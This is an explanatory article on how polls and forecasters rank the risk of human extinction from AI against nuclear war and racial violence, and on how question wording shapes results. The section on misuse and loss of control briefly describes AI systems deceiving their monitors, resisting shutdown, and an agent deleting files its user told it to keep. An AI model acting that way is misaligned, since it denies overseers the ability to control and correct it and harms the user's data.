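# Fear of extinction by machines and by human conflict: how people compare war, racial violence and artificial intelligence

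## What is being compared

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers divide its possible causes into natural ones, such as an asteroid strike, and human-made ones, such as weapons and new technology. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that natural causes are extremely unlikely to kill everyone, while the risk from human-made causes is far more uncertain. Violence between people is the oldest human-made danger, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the newest.

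Pollsters, psychologists and forecasters have all studied how people weigh the danger from other humans against the danger from machines, and their rankings differ. Some of the difference is real disagreement about the world, but much of it arises because people use "extinction", "war", "AI" and "fear" to mean different things.

### Extinction and catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. There is no agreed threshold for how many people must die. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that requires 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that requires the deaths of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, which is more than 10 million but well short of 10% of the world's population.

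In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives the tournament's definitions. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000, so a few thousand people could still be alive. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under this definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

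The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Some entrants were superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate short-run predictions in forecasting tournaments. Their median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% from nuclear weapons, about twice the 2.13% from AI. For extinction by 2100, it was 0.38% from AI, about five times the 0.074% from nuclear weapons.

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure explains the reversal. It implies that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, against about 18% of AI catastrophes, though the division is rough because the figures are medians from separate questions. The superforecasters evidently thought that some people would very probably survive a nuclear war, and were much less sure of that with AI.

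The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean either human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century is for existential catastrophe, so it is not directly comparable with an estimate for extinction alone.

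### From hate crime to nuclear war

Human conflict means violence between people or groups, at any scale. A hate crime, in which the attacker picks a victim because of the victim's group, may harm one person. Riots can kill dozens or hundreds. Civil wars and genocides (attempts to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group) have killed hundreds of thousands and in some cases millions. The death toll of a nuclear war can only be estimated with models. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. In that team's model, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. A rival team expects less soot and a milder outcome.

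The range from one death to five billion spans nearly ten orders of magnitude. When pollsters list "war" or "violence", respondents have to decide for themselves which part of that range to consider.

Racial and ethnic tension, also called "race tensions" here, is hostility between racial or ethnic groups, within a country or across borders. The term is unrelated to "AI races", a category in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that covers military or corporate competition over AI.

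People mostly fear racial tension for the harm it does to persons and societies: assaults, discrimination, neighbours who no longer trust each other, a country that comes apart. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review has headings for climate change, biological agents, nuclear war, AI and physics experiments, and none for racial or ethnic violence. That seems right for a list of extinction threats. Someone who kills for the sake of their own group normally wants that group to survive. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, planned to spare its own several thousand members. (Under the tournament's rule of 5,000, that might still have counted as extinction.)

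Racial tension could lead to extinction by escalating. Hostility would have to turn into large-scale violence, the violence would have to draw in states with nuclear weapons, those states would have to fire them in large numbers, and the aftermath would have to kill the survivors. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each of the four steps had a probability of 1 in 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of the chain would be 1 in 10,000.

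The early steps are plausible. Mass killing between religious communities accompanied the partition of India and Pakistan in 1947, and the two states have fought several wars since. Both now have nuclear weapons, although their hostility is as much religious and national as ethnic. The last step, to extinction, is harder. ÓhÉigeartaigh grants that one catastrophe can set off others, and that a world damaged by nuclear war would cope badly with the next threat, but he still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats in combination.

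Racial violence is still a serious matter. Critics of extinction research object that it can draw attention away from catastrophes that living peoples, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples, already suffer. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Humanity survived, so a ranking based only on extinction would give those deaths no weight. Someone can worry most about racial conflict and rank it last among extinction threats without contradicting themselves.

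### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool or weapon. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a family out of its savings is misusing AI, and so is a group that uses an AI system to help make a pathogen. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving their monitors or resisting shutdown, and a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity. An AI agent that deletes files its user told it to keep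 is out of control in the everyday sense, but the report would class this as a reliability problem.

Some experts think AI could plausibly lead to outcomes as extreme as extinction. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes loss of control of a highly capable general system as the most discussed AI scenario and the one most directly linked to extinction. Fear of misuse is more like the older fears of human conflict, because a person who dreads what a hostile government would do with AI is largely afraid of the government.

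Splitting AI danger into two kinds leaves some risks out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has four categories: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks (accidents that follow from poor safety practice) and rogue AIs. An accident at a careless laboratory involves no intent to harm, and need not involve a system that defies anyone. Two armies that rush to hand decisions to machines because each fears the other don't fit neatly into either kind. The *International AI Safety Report* adds "systemic risks" such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy, and notes that its categories overlap. A war that AI helps to cause is hard to place in a comparison with human conflict, because a respondent could reasonably count it as an AI danger or as a human conflict.

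### What a survey can measure

"What people fear most" can be a headline for at least four different measurements.

| What the survey measures | A question of that kind | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | How worried are you about racial violence? | How likely the respondent thinks it is |
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity: very, somewhat, not very, not at all? | What "somewhat" means to that person |
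| Choice of the single likeliest cause | Which of these is most likely to end humanity? | How likely any of them is, and which came second |
| Numerical probability | What is the percentage chance that nuclear war causes extinction by 2100? | Whether the respondent had any number in mind beforehand |

One person can give a different top answer to nearly every row. For example, a woman might worry most about racial violence because strangers have attacked her for her race. She might also think that nuclear war is the most likely of the three to kill a great many people this century, and that AI is the most likely to cause extinction, though she puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. These answers are consistent, but a survey with only one of the questions would misrepresent her views.

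The threat a group ranks first can depend on how its members' answers are combined. Suppose 60 people out of 100 give nuclear war a 2% chance of ending humanity and AI a 1% chance, while the other 40 give nuclear war 1% and AI 20%. Most people consider nuclear war the more likely cause, and it has the higher median probability. But the average probability is 8.6% for AI and 1.6% for nuclear war. Even a small minority with very high estimates can raise the average substantially without changing which threat most people consider more likely.

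Numerical estimates from untrained respondents may be no more exact than ratings on a worry scale. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave them as odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, though nobody in the exchange could say how much weaker.

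The form of the question also affects the answers. A closed question offers a list of answers, and an open question lets respondents name their own. People can choose AI from a list even if they would never have thought of it unprompted, but they can't choose racial hatred if the list omits it. Open questions avoid both problems, but respondents write things like "greed" or "ourselves", and a researcher then has to decide whether that means war.

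Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. Civil wars and genocides have base rates, but there is very little past evidence from which to calculate one for human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one attempt, which used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate the risk from natural causes at below 1 in 870,000 a year, along with a critic's caution that the figure ignores the fragile systems on which modern civilisation depends. Estimates of extinction by AI have no comparable record to draw on, so they rely heavily on argument and judgement.

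This difficulty applies to superforecasters too. They earned the name on questions that resolve within about two years, far short of 2100. Even on short-term questions, they may be no more accurate than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that there are limits to what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

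### How AI came to stand beside nuclear war

The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry that machines might escape human control. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many people in the field signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement arguing that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies.

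The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The release compared the moment with early discussions of atomic energy and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer. Some observers were suspicious of companies that warned about their own product, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

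The statement is about priority, which is not one of the four measures in the table. People often take it to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, and the press release encouraged that reading with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Priority depends on how likely a danger is, how bad it would be, what anyone can do about it and how much others already spend on it. The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one, but still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Someone could sincerely have signed the statement whether they thought extinction by AI far less likely than a nuclear war or far more likely, and the list of names does not show how many signatories held each view.

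## Polls on what might end humanity

YouGov, which polls members of its own online panel, began asking Britons to compare AI with nuclear war in 2016, seven years before the Center for AI Safety mentioned both in one sentence. In its polls, and in others that cover both dangers, far more people choose nuclear war than AI. Polls that ask only about AI find much higher figures for it, and in September 2026 one passed 60% and another passed 70%. These results are compatible because answers about AI depend heavily on how the question is asked.

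### The YouGov list

YouGov asks respondents to select up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. The January 2022 list had ten causes: nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid, a volcano or tsunami, the death of the bees, a solar flare, a religious apocalypse, "robots / artificial intelligence" and an alien invasion (YouGov, 2022). YouGov's American version also includes a zombie apocalypse. Neither list includes racial or ethnic violence, or non-nuclear war. A respondent who fears a race war would have to choose "other", which no more than 7% of all respondents did in any of the three waves with full tables. The series can therefore be used to compare fear of AI with fear of nuclear war, but not with fear of racial conflict.

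| Wave | Nuclear war | Climate change | Robots or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | 38% | 31% | 5% |
| Britain, January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 7% |
| Britain, March 2022 | 61% | 41% | about 7% |
| Britain, 2023 | 55% | 38% | 17% |
| Britain, January 2025 | about two thirds | – | – |
| United States, August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| United States, September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 12% |

The 2016 figures for nuclear war and climate change come from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause…*. It appeared the day after a presidential debate in which Donald Trump called nuclear weapons the biggest threat to the United States. Only 2% of people in Britain thought humanity would die out within 100 years.

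YouGov interviewed 1,747 British adults on 21–23 January 2022 and found that nearly equal shares chose nuclear war and climate change as things that might end humanity. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. YouGov reported that by March the share choosing nuclear war had risen 18 points to 61%, while the shares for all other causes had stayed about the same. In January, respondents had chosen a little over two causes each on average, so many had not used all their choices and could add nuclear war without dropping another cause.

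Russia's invasion of Ukraine seems to have changed how people thought humanity might end more than how likely they thought that was. In January 2022, 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime. The share was 9–11% in 2023, no higher than the year before, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023), although 55% still chose nuclear war as a likely cause.

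News does not always have this effect. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the share choosing a pandemic went only from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, a change that YouGov put within the margin of error. In the same poll, 25% said that the response to the pandemic had lowered their confidence in human survival, and only 19% said that it had raised it. These answers fit poorly with the explanation that the share barely changed because people had just watched humanity survive a pandemic.

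The share of respondents who chose AI rose from 7% in January 2022 to 17% in 2023, a year after the invasion. YouGov published the 2023 poll soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement warning about AI, but ChatGPT had also been released since the earlier poll, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise. YouGov described AI as the only cause to have gained ground in 15 months. This is true compared with March 2022, when 61% chose nuclear war, but since January 2022 nuclear war had gained 12 points and AI 10.

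Many more people wanted the government to prepare for AI than put it among their top three likely causes of human extinction. Support for contingency plans against robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. In January 2022, 72% wanted plans for the death of the bees, though only 16% had put it in their top three.

The next British wave consisted of online interviews with 2,225 adults on 20 and 21 January 2025 (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). Two thirds of the respondents chose nuclear war, according to Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*. That is the highest share in the British waves described here. Shawcroft's article gives no figure for AI. She is vice chair of London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

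YouGov put the same question to Americans twice later that year. The first survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August. AI came fifth of the eleven causes with 16%, behind an asteroid. Adults under 30 were the most likely to choose AI, at 21%, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over, but almost three times as many of these young adults (61%) chose nuclear war.

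In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a survey of 1,101 adult citizens on 25–27 September, AI had fallen four points to 12% and seventh place, behind volcanoes and a religious apocalypse. The drop may not reflect a real change in opinion. It is close to the largest change that chance would normally produce with samples of this size. The other published questions in the September survey were also about God, the Bible and the end of the world, and they may have led respondents to think of other ways humanity could end.

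### How the form of the question moves AI

From 7 to 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, one at a time. For each cause, it asked separately how likely they thought it was and how concerned they were about it.

The poll was YouGov's second attempt. Earlier that month it had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, straight after a question that mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from critics on social media and in the press, YouGov put the extinction question first in the new poll, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and added the eight other causes. Even so, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, the same share as before.

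The surrounding questions therefore made almost no difference to the results, but asking about likelihood instead of concern did. Of the nine possible causes, AI ranked fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood. More people thought an asteroid was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity than the 44% who thought AI was, but fewer were concerned about an asteroid than about AI. Nuclear weapons ranked first for likelihood, at 70%, and tied with world war for first on concern, at 66%.

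The gap was widest for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. Some believers are apparently not troubled by the prospect. In YouGov's Rapture survey two years later, 9% said thinking about the end of the world made them excited, and another 22% felt equally excited and scared.

Before naming any cause, YouGov's April 2023 poll asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46% about AI doing so. These answers make little logical sense, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race must also fear that it will end. YouGov attributes them to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than the general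 event that includes it. Naming a danger seems to raise concern about it, so a survey about a single danger, such as AI, will raise concern only about that danger.

The nonprofit research group Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in the same month and adjusted the results to match the population. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war. Only 4% chose AI, which came last of the five named causes, behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic. Yet 22% of the same people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought it was at least moderately likely to do so within ten.

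An invented example shows how large such a gap can be. Ten people rate four dangers, and each then names the one they think most likely to end humanity.

| Respondents | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Nuclear war | AI | Climate change, a pandemic |
| Three people | Climate change | AI | Nuclear war, a pandemic |
| Two people | A pandemic | None | Nuclear war, climate change, AI |

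On the single-choice question nuclear war gets five votes, climate change three, a pandemic two and AI none. On the ratings, eight of the ten people think AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, against five for nuclear war, three for climate change and two for a pandemic. AI is last by one method and first by the other, and nobody has changed their mind. One newspaper could truthfully report that 80% of people think AI likely to destroy humanity, and another that not one person considers it the greatest threat. A single choice throws away everyone's second place, and in this group AI has nothing but second places. (Real opinion in April 2023 was less extreme, since nuclear weapons were ahead of AI on the ratings too.)

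To find out how many people would name AI unprompted, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, in their own words, the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. They sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model and checked the results by hand. About 9% mentioned AI or robots, roughly half the 17% who had picked AI from YouGov's list the year before.

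AI's share halved in the open survey even though nearly everyone there named three things, whereas YouGov's respondents chose only about two. The extra answers would be expected to raise the percentages, and climate change did get 58% in the open survey against 38% on YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, or that they think of it but fear looking silly. Listing AI as an option would remove either obstacle.

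Which danger ranked first depends on how Elsey and Moss grouped the answers. Climate change led the separate categories, with nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction second at 42%. But many people had just written "war". When Elsey and Moss combined all mentions of war, mass violence and such weapons, 75% of people had named at least one of them, compared with 65% for all environmental causes together. The war category also included "mass violence" of any kind, so an answer like "race war" would probably have been counted there. Readers cannot tell from the total how many people gave such answers.

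| Poll | What respondents did | Nuclear war | AI | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated how likely each cause was | 70% | 44% | Seventh of nine |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated their concern about each cause | 66% | 46% | Fifth of nine |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Selected up to three from a list | 55% | 17% | About fifth |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Named three without a list | 42% | 9% | Just behind natural disasters |
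| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose one from a list | 42% | 4% | Last of five |

For every 100 people who thought nuclear weapons likely to end humanity, about 63 thought the same of AI. The figure was about 31 when people could select up to three causes and about 10 when they had to choose one. The polls also differ in country and year, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the lower figures are what one would expect if AI is a common secondary fear and rarely the main one. Nuclear war was ahead of AI in all five rows.

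Results also depend on the time limit and the wording of the answers. YouGov's 44% and Rethink Priorities' 22% both come from April 2023 and the same country, but YouGov set no deadline and counted "somewhat likely", while Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years and counted "moderately likely" and above. People can also think AI may well end humanity without worrying about it often. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind, 72% said only a little or not at all.

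### Polls about AI alone

Two YouGov polls four weeks apart show most clearly how answers change when people aren't given a list. In the Rapture survey of late September 2025, 12% of Americans chose AI. In a survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) dates the second survey to 23–27 October. It is hard to think of any event in those four weeks that would explain the 41-point difference.

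Some of the 53% may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster suggests. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have said both. The two views are compatible, because a machine could escape human control without being smarter than people, but it seems more likely that many respondents considered each statement separately and found it believable.

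The Argument, an American online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

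By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause extinction and named it as a top issue. That is roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, and most of the people who named AI must have had some other concern about it, perhaps jobs. These fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded. It would be too strong to say that the others who expected extinction don't care about it. A limit of two issues hides lower-ranked concerns, as a limit of one danger does, so AI could be third for a great many voters without appearing in the result. Voters may also think that politicians can do something about rents but not about extinction.

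The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents and amid public warnings from AI researchers and executives. It asked them to rate the risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*.

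The 63% includes people with very different beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might well call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake, and would be counted with someone who is almost certain of it. The 17% in the top category is harder to explain this way. In the breakdown from Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), that share is 17% among both Kamala Harris's voters and Donald Trump's.

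The parties did differ lower down the scale. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, against 60% of Trump voters. On YouGov's list in August 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%). Events in the intervening year could have caused this reversal, but the limit of three choices is a simpler explanation. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans (56% against 12%), which left them fewer choices for AI. Elsey and Moss suspected the same of their British sample, where voters for the right-wing Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention AI and were among the less likely to mention climate change. If this explanation is right, the list can mislead about who fears AI as well as how many people do.

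The highest of the 2026 figures comes from a national poll of American adults that Quinnipiac University released on 30 September. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, a total of 73%. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will end", and it is easy to agree with. Some of the 73% may also have been thinking of people armed with AI, since more respondents feared human misuse of AI than feared autonomous AI agents.

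News coverage in September could have raised Quinnipiac's figure, but the question's wording alone may produce one that high. In December 2025, well before the September 2026 warnings, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. The stricter wording that YouGov uses in America gives far lower numbers. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024 were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That was ten points lower than in April 2023, so concern has not risen steadily since ChatGPT appeared. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on…* reports that when the question was broadened in early 2026 to "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned.

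### Whether AI has overtaken nuclear war

None of the 2026 polls can show that AI has overtaken war, because none gives a figure for war alongside its figure for AI. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI isn't directly comparable with the 51% for nuclear war in YouGov's last American list, because Quinnipiac asked people to rate a threat and YouGov asked them to choose from a list. In the April 2023 poll, which asked people to rate both, concern about nuclear weapons was 20 points higher than concern about AI. If Quinnipiac had asked whether nuclear weapons could potentially threaten human survival, more than 73% might easily have said yes.

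The latest published poll that lists AI and nuclear war together appears to be YouGov's of 25–27 September 2025, a year before the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. Much has happened in AI since then, and AI has probably gained some ground, but it was 39 points behind nuclear war in that poll. The largest shift in the series came when the invasion of Ukraine moved the figure for nuclear war by 18 points in a few weeks. Unless that figure has fallen since September 2025, AI would need a rise more than twice as large to draw level.

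## Surveys that rank racial conflict, violence and AI among other fears

YouGov's list of extinction causes leaves out racial violence. Surveys of everyday fears include it alongside world war, civil unrest and AI, but they don't cover human extinction. The best match for this comparison is Chapman University's yearly survey of American adults. A little under a third of them are afraid of racial or hate crime, more than half are afraid of another world war, and about half are afraid of each of the AI effects near the top of the list.

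### The Chapman survey

Chapman University has run the survey every year since 2014 except 2020, when the pandemic stopped it, according to its *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025). Respondents say how afraid they are of each item on a long list. Chapman ranks the items by the share who are afraid or very afraid, so the ranking measures worry rather than how likely people think each item is.

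The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,015 adults online between 24 March and 8 April 2025. It recruits most of its panel by picking postal addresses at random, which is better than relying on volunteers. The *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) gives a margin of error of 3.6 points. About half of the invited panel members completed the survey, but most people never join such a panel, so the overall response rate is 2%. SSRS weights the answers by age, race, education, party and other characteristics, but weighting can't remove the bias if people who join panels are more or less fearful than similar people who don't. SSRS also invited only English-language panel members, which probably leaves out some immigrants with good reason to fear ethnic hostility.

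The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) and *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). The 2026 figures come from the top ten in *America’s Top Fears Just Changed* (2026), an article by KPQ, a local radio station in Washington State.

| Afraid or very afraid of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 65.2% | 69.1% | 61.1% |
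| US involvement in another world war | 55.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| Biological warfare | 52.5% | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| Terrorist attack | 52.7% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| AI harming the political process | not listed | not listed | 51.9% |
| AI hurting the economy | not listed | not listed | 49.7% |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% | 49.2% | outside top ten |
| Widespread civil unrest | 49.2% | 45.3% | outside top ten |
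| Violent overthrow of the US government | 39.8% | 36.1% | outside top ten |
| Racial or hate crime | 30.9% | 31.3% | outside top ten |

The tenth item in 2026 was a terrorist attack at 47.3%, so anything outside the top ten that year had at most that share.

Press reports give different 2026 figures for fear of world war: 51.9% in the magazine Popular Science and 58% from KPQ. The 51.9% looks like a mistake, because Popular Science gives the same figure for fear of AI harming the political process, which it describes as slightly behind. KPQ's 58% fits the order of the list. Popular Science also calls 2026 the first year with questions about AI, although AI replacing workers was on both earlier lists. Chapman made a similar mistake in its table of changes between those two years, *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)*, which leaves the 2024 figure for AI blank.

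### How AI reached the top ten

Two AI items entered the top ten in 2026, at third and seventh place, but the figures give little evidence that Americans had become much more afraid of AI in a year.

Neither item was on the list in 2024 or 2025. The only AI item Chapman asked about in both years was AI replacing people in the workforce, and it was still on the list in 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, the transcript of an American radio report, puts it in the top 25 but below the top ten. Its share was therefore at most 47.3%, about two points below its 2025 share. With samples of this size, chance alone can produce a change of about five points between two years, so this fear may not have fallen, though there is no sign that it surged.

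AI also rose in the ranking because other fears declined. Eight of the items in the 2026 top ten were on the 2025 list, and a smaller share of respondents feared seven of them in 2026. Fear of corrupt officials fell by 8 points, economic collapse by 7.6 and a loved one becoming seriously ill by 7.1. AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026 at 51.9%, a percentage that would have ranked 13th in 2025.

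World war was the exception among the eight. It rose from sixth place to second by gaining 2.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A year earlier, the rankings had been misleading in the opposite direction, making fear of war appear to fall. Chapman University (2025) reported that the number of war fears in the top ten had dropped from six to two. The 2024 count reaches six only if it includes cyberterrorism, which was still in the top ten in 2025, so on the same definition the drop was from six to three. The percentages changed much less. Fear of biological warfare dropped out of the top ten after falling 0.2 percentage points, and fear of a world war rose slightly. Americans were about as afraid of war as before, but more were afraid of economic collapse and polluted water.

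Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, a separate series, supports the view that fear of AI was roughly level. It tracks the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest figure, from 22–28 June 2026, is 52%. So the large increase came around the time ChatGPT became widely known, three years before AI reached Chapman's top ten. Chapman collected its 2026 answers in the spring, and neither survey can show how the AI incidents of the following summer affected opinion.

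In 2026, Chapman did change the range of AI dangers it asked about. Besides politics, the economy and jobs, the survey covered AI harming the environment, which ranked 18th, just behind high medical bills, and AI harming personal relationships, which was also in the top 25. With five items, AI had more chances to rank high than a danger with only one. Chapman also splits nuclear weapons into separate items for Russia (53.7% in 2025), North Korea (49.8%) and Iran (48.0%). Adding these percentages would not give the share of people who fear nuclear war, because many people must have chosen all three.

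The most common AI fear was also the one closest to Americans' most common fear overall, corrupt officials. That fear has ranked first in Chapman's survey for over a decade, which the Chapman sociologist Steven Pfaff attributes to a belief that money has distorted politics. People who already think the political process is corrupt may find it easy to believe that AI will make it worse. If so, the 51.9% partly reflects distrust of politicians, who might abuse AI too.

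Fear of AI taking jobs seems to be more than a fear for one's own job. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Americans afraid of being unemployed rose from 30.1% to 44.6%, while fear of AI replacing workers rose by only 2.4 points. The rise in fear of unemployment is so large that a change in how Chapman asked the question might explain it. David Brancaccio, the Marketplace correspondent who reported on the 2026 results, similarly interpreted the two new items as worry about what AI will do to whole systems. He added that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but he couldn't tell from the data whether using it reassures people or people who like technology use it more.

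Some headlines have overstated small gaps in the ranking. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, continues "Than a Loved One Getting Cancer". This comparison rests on 51.9% for AI harming the political process against 51.8% for a loved one becoming seriously ill. In a survey of about 1,200 people, that difference is roughly one person. Popular Science pointed out that the margin of error of 3.79 points makes the order of the third to tenth places uncertain. Chapman's item is also worded "seriously ill" and doesn't mention cancer, which might well have frightened more people.

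### Where racial violence comes on the list

Racial or hate crime ranked 50th of the 67 fears on the 2025 list, just below government restrictions on firearms and just above sexual assault by a stranger. AI replacing workers ranked 17th, almost 18 points higher, which is far too large a gap to be explained by sampling error. Fear of racial or hate crime had barely changed since 2024.

Hate crime's low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that Americans care much less about racial conflict than about AI. Violent crimes against individuals all rank fairly low on Chapman's list, with murder by a stranger at 33.5%, barely above hate crime, whereas the AI items describe changes to the whole country. The national items closest to racial conflict are civil unrest, at 45.3%, and the violent overthrow of the government, at 36.1%. People who fear race riots, armed militias or angry crowds after an election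 could all have chosen civil unrest, and the total doesn't separate them. Even if all those answers had been about race, civil unrest would still have been about four points behind AI replacing workers.

National totals are also a poor guide to a danger that falls mainly on minorities. In a hypothetical country that is 60% white, if 20% of white people and 50% of everyone else feared hate crime, the national figure would be 32%, close to Chapman's 31.3%. Chapman's ranked lists give only the total, so they don't show whether such a gap exists.

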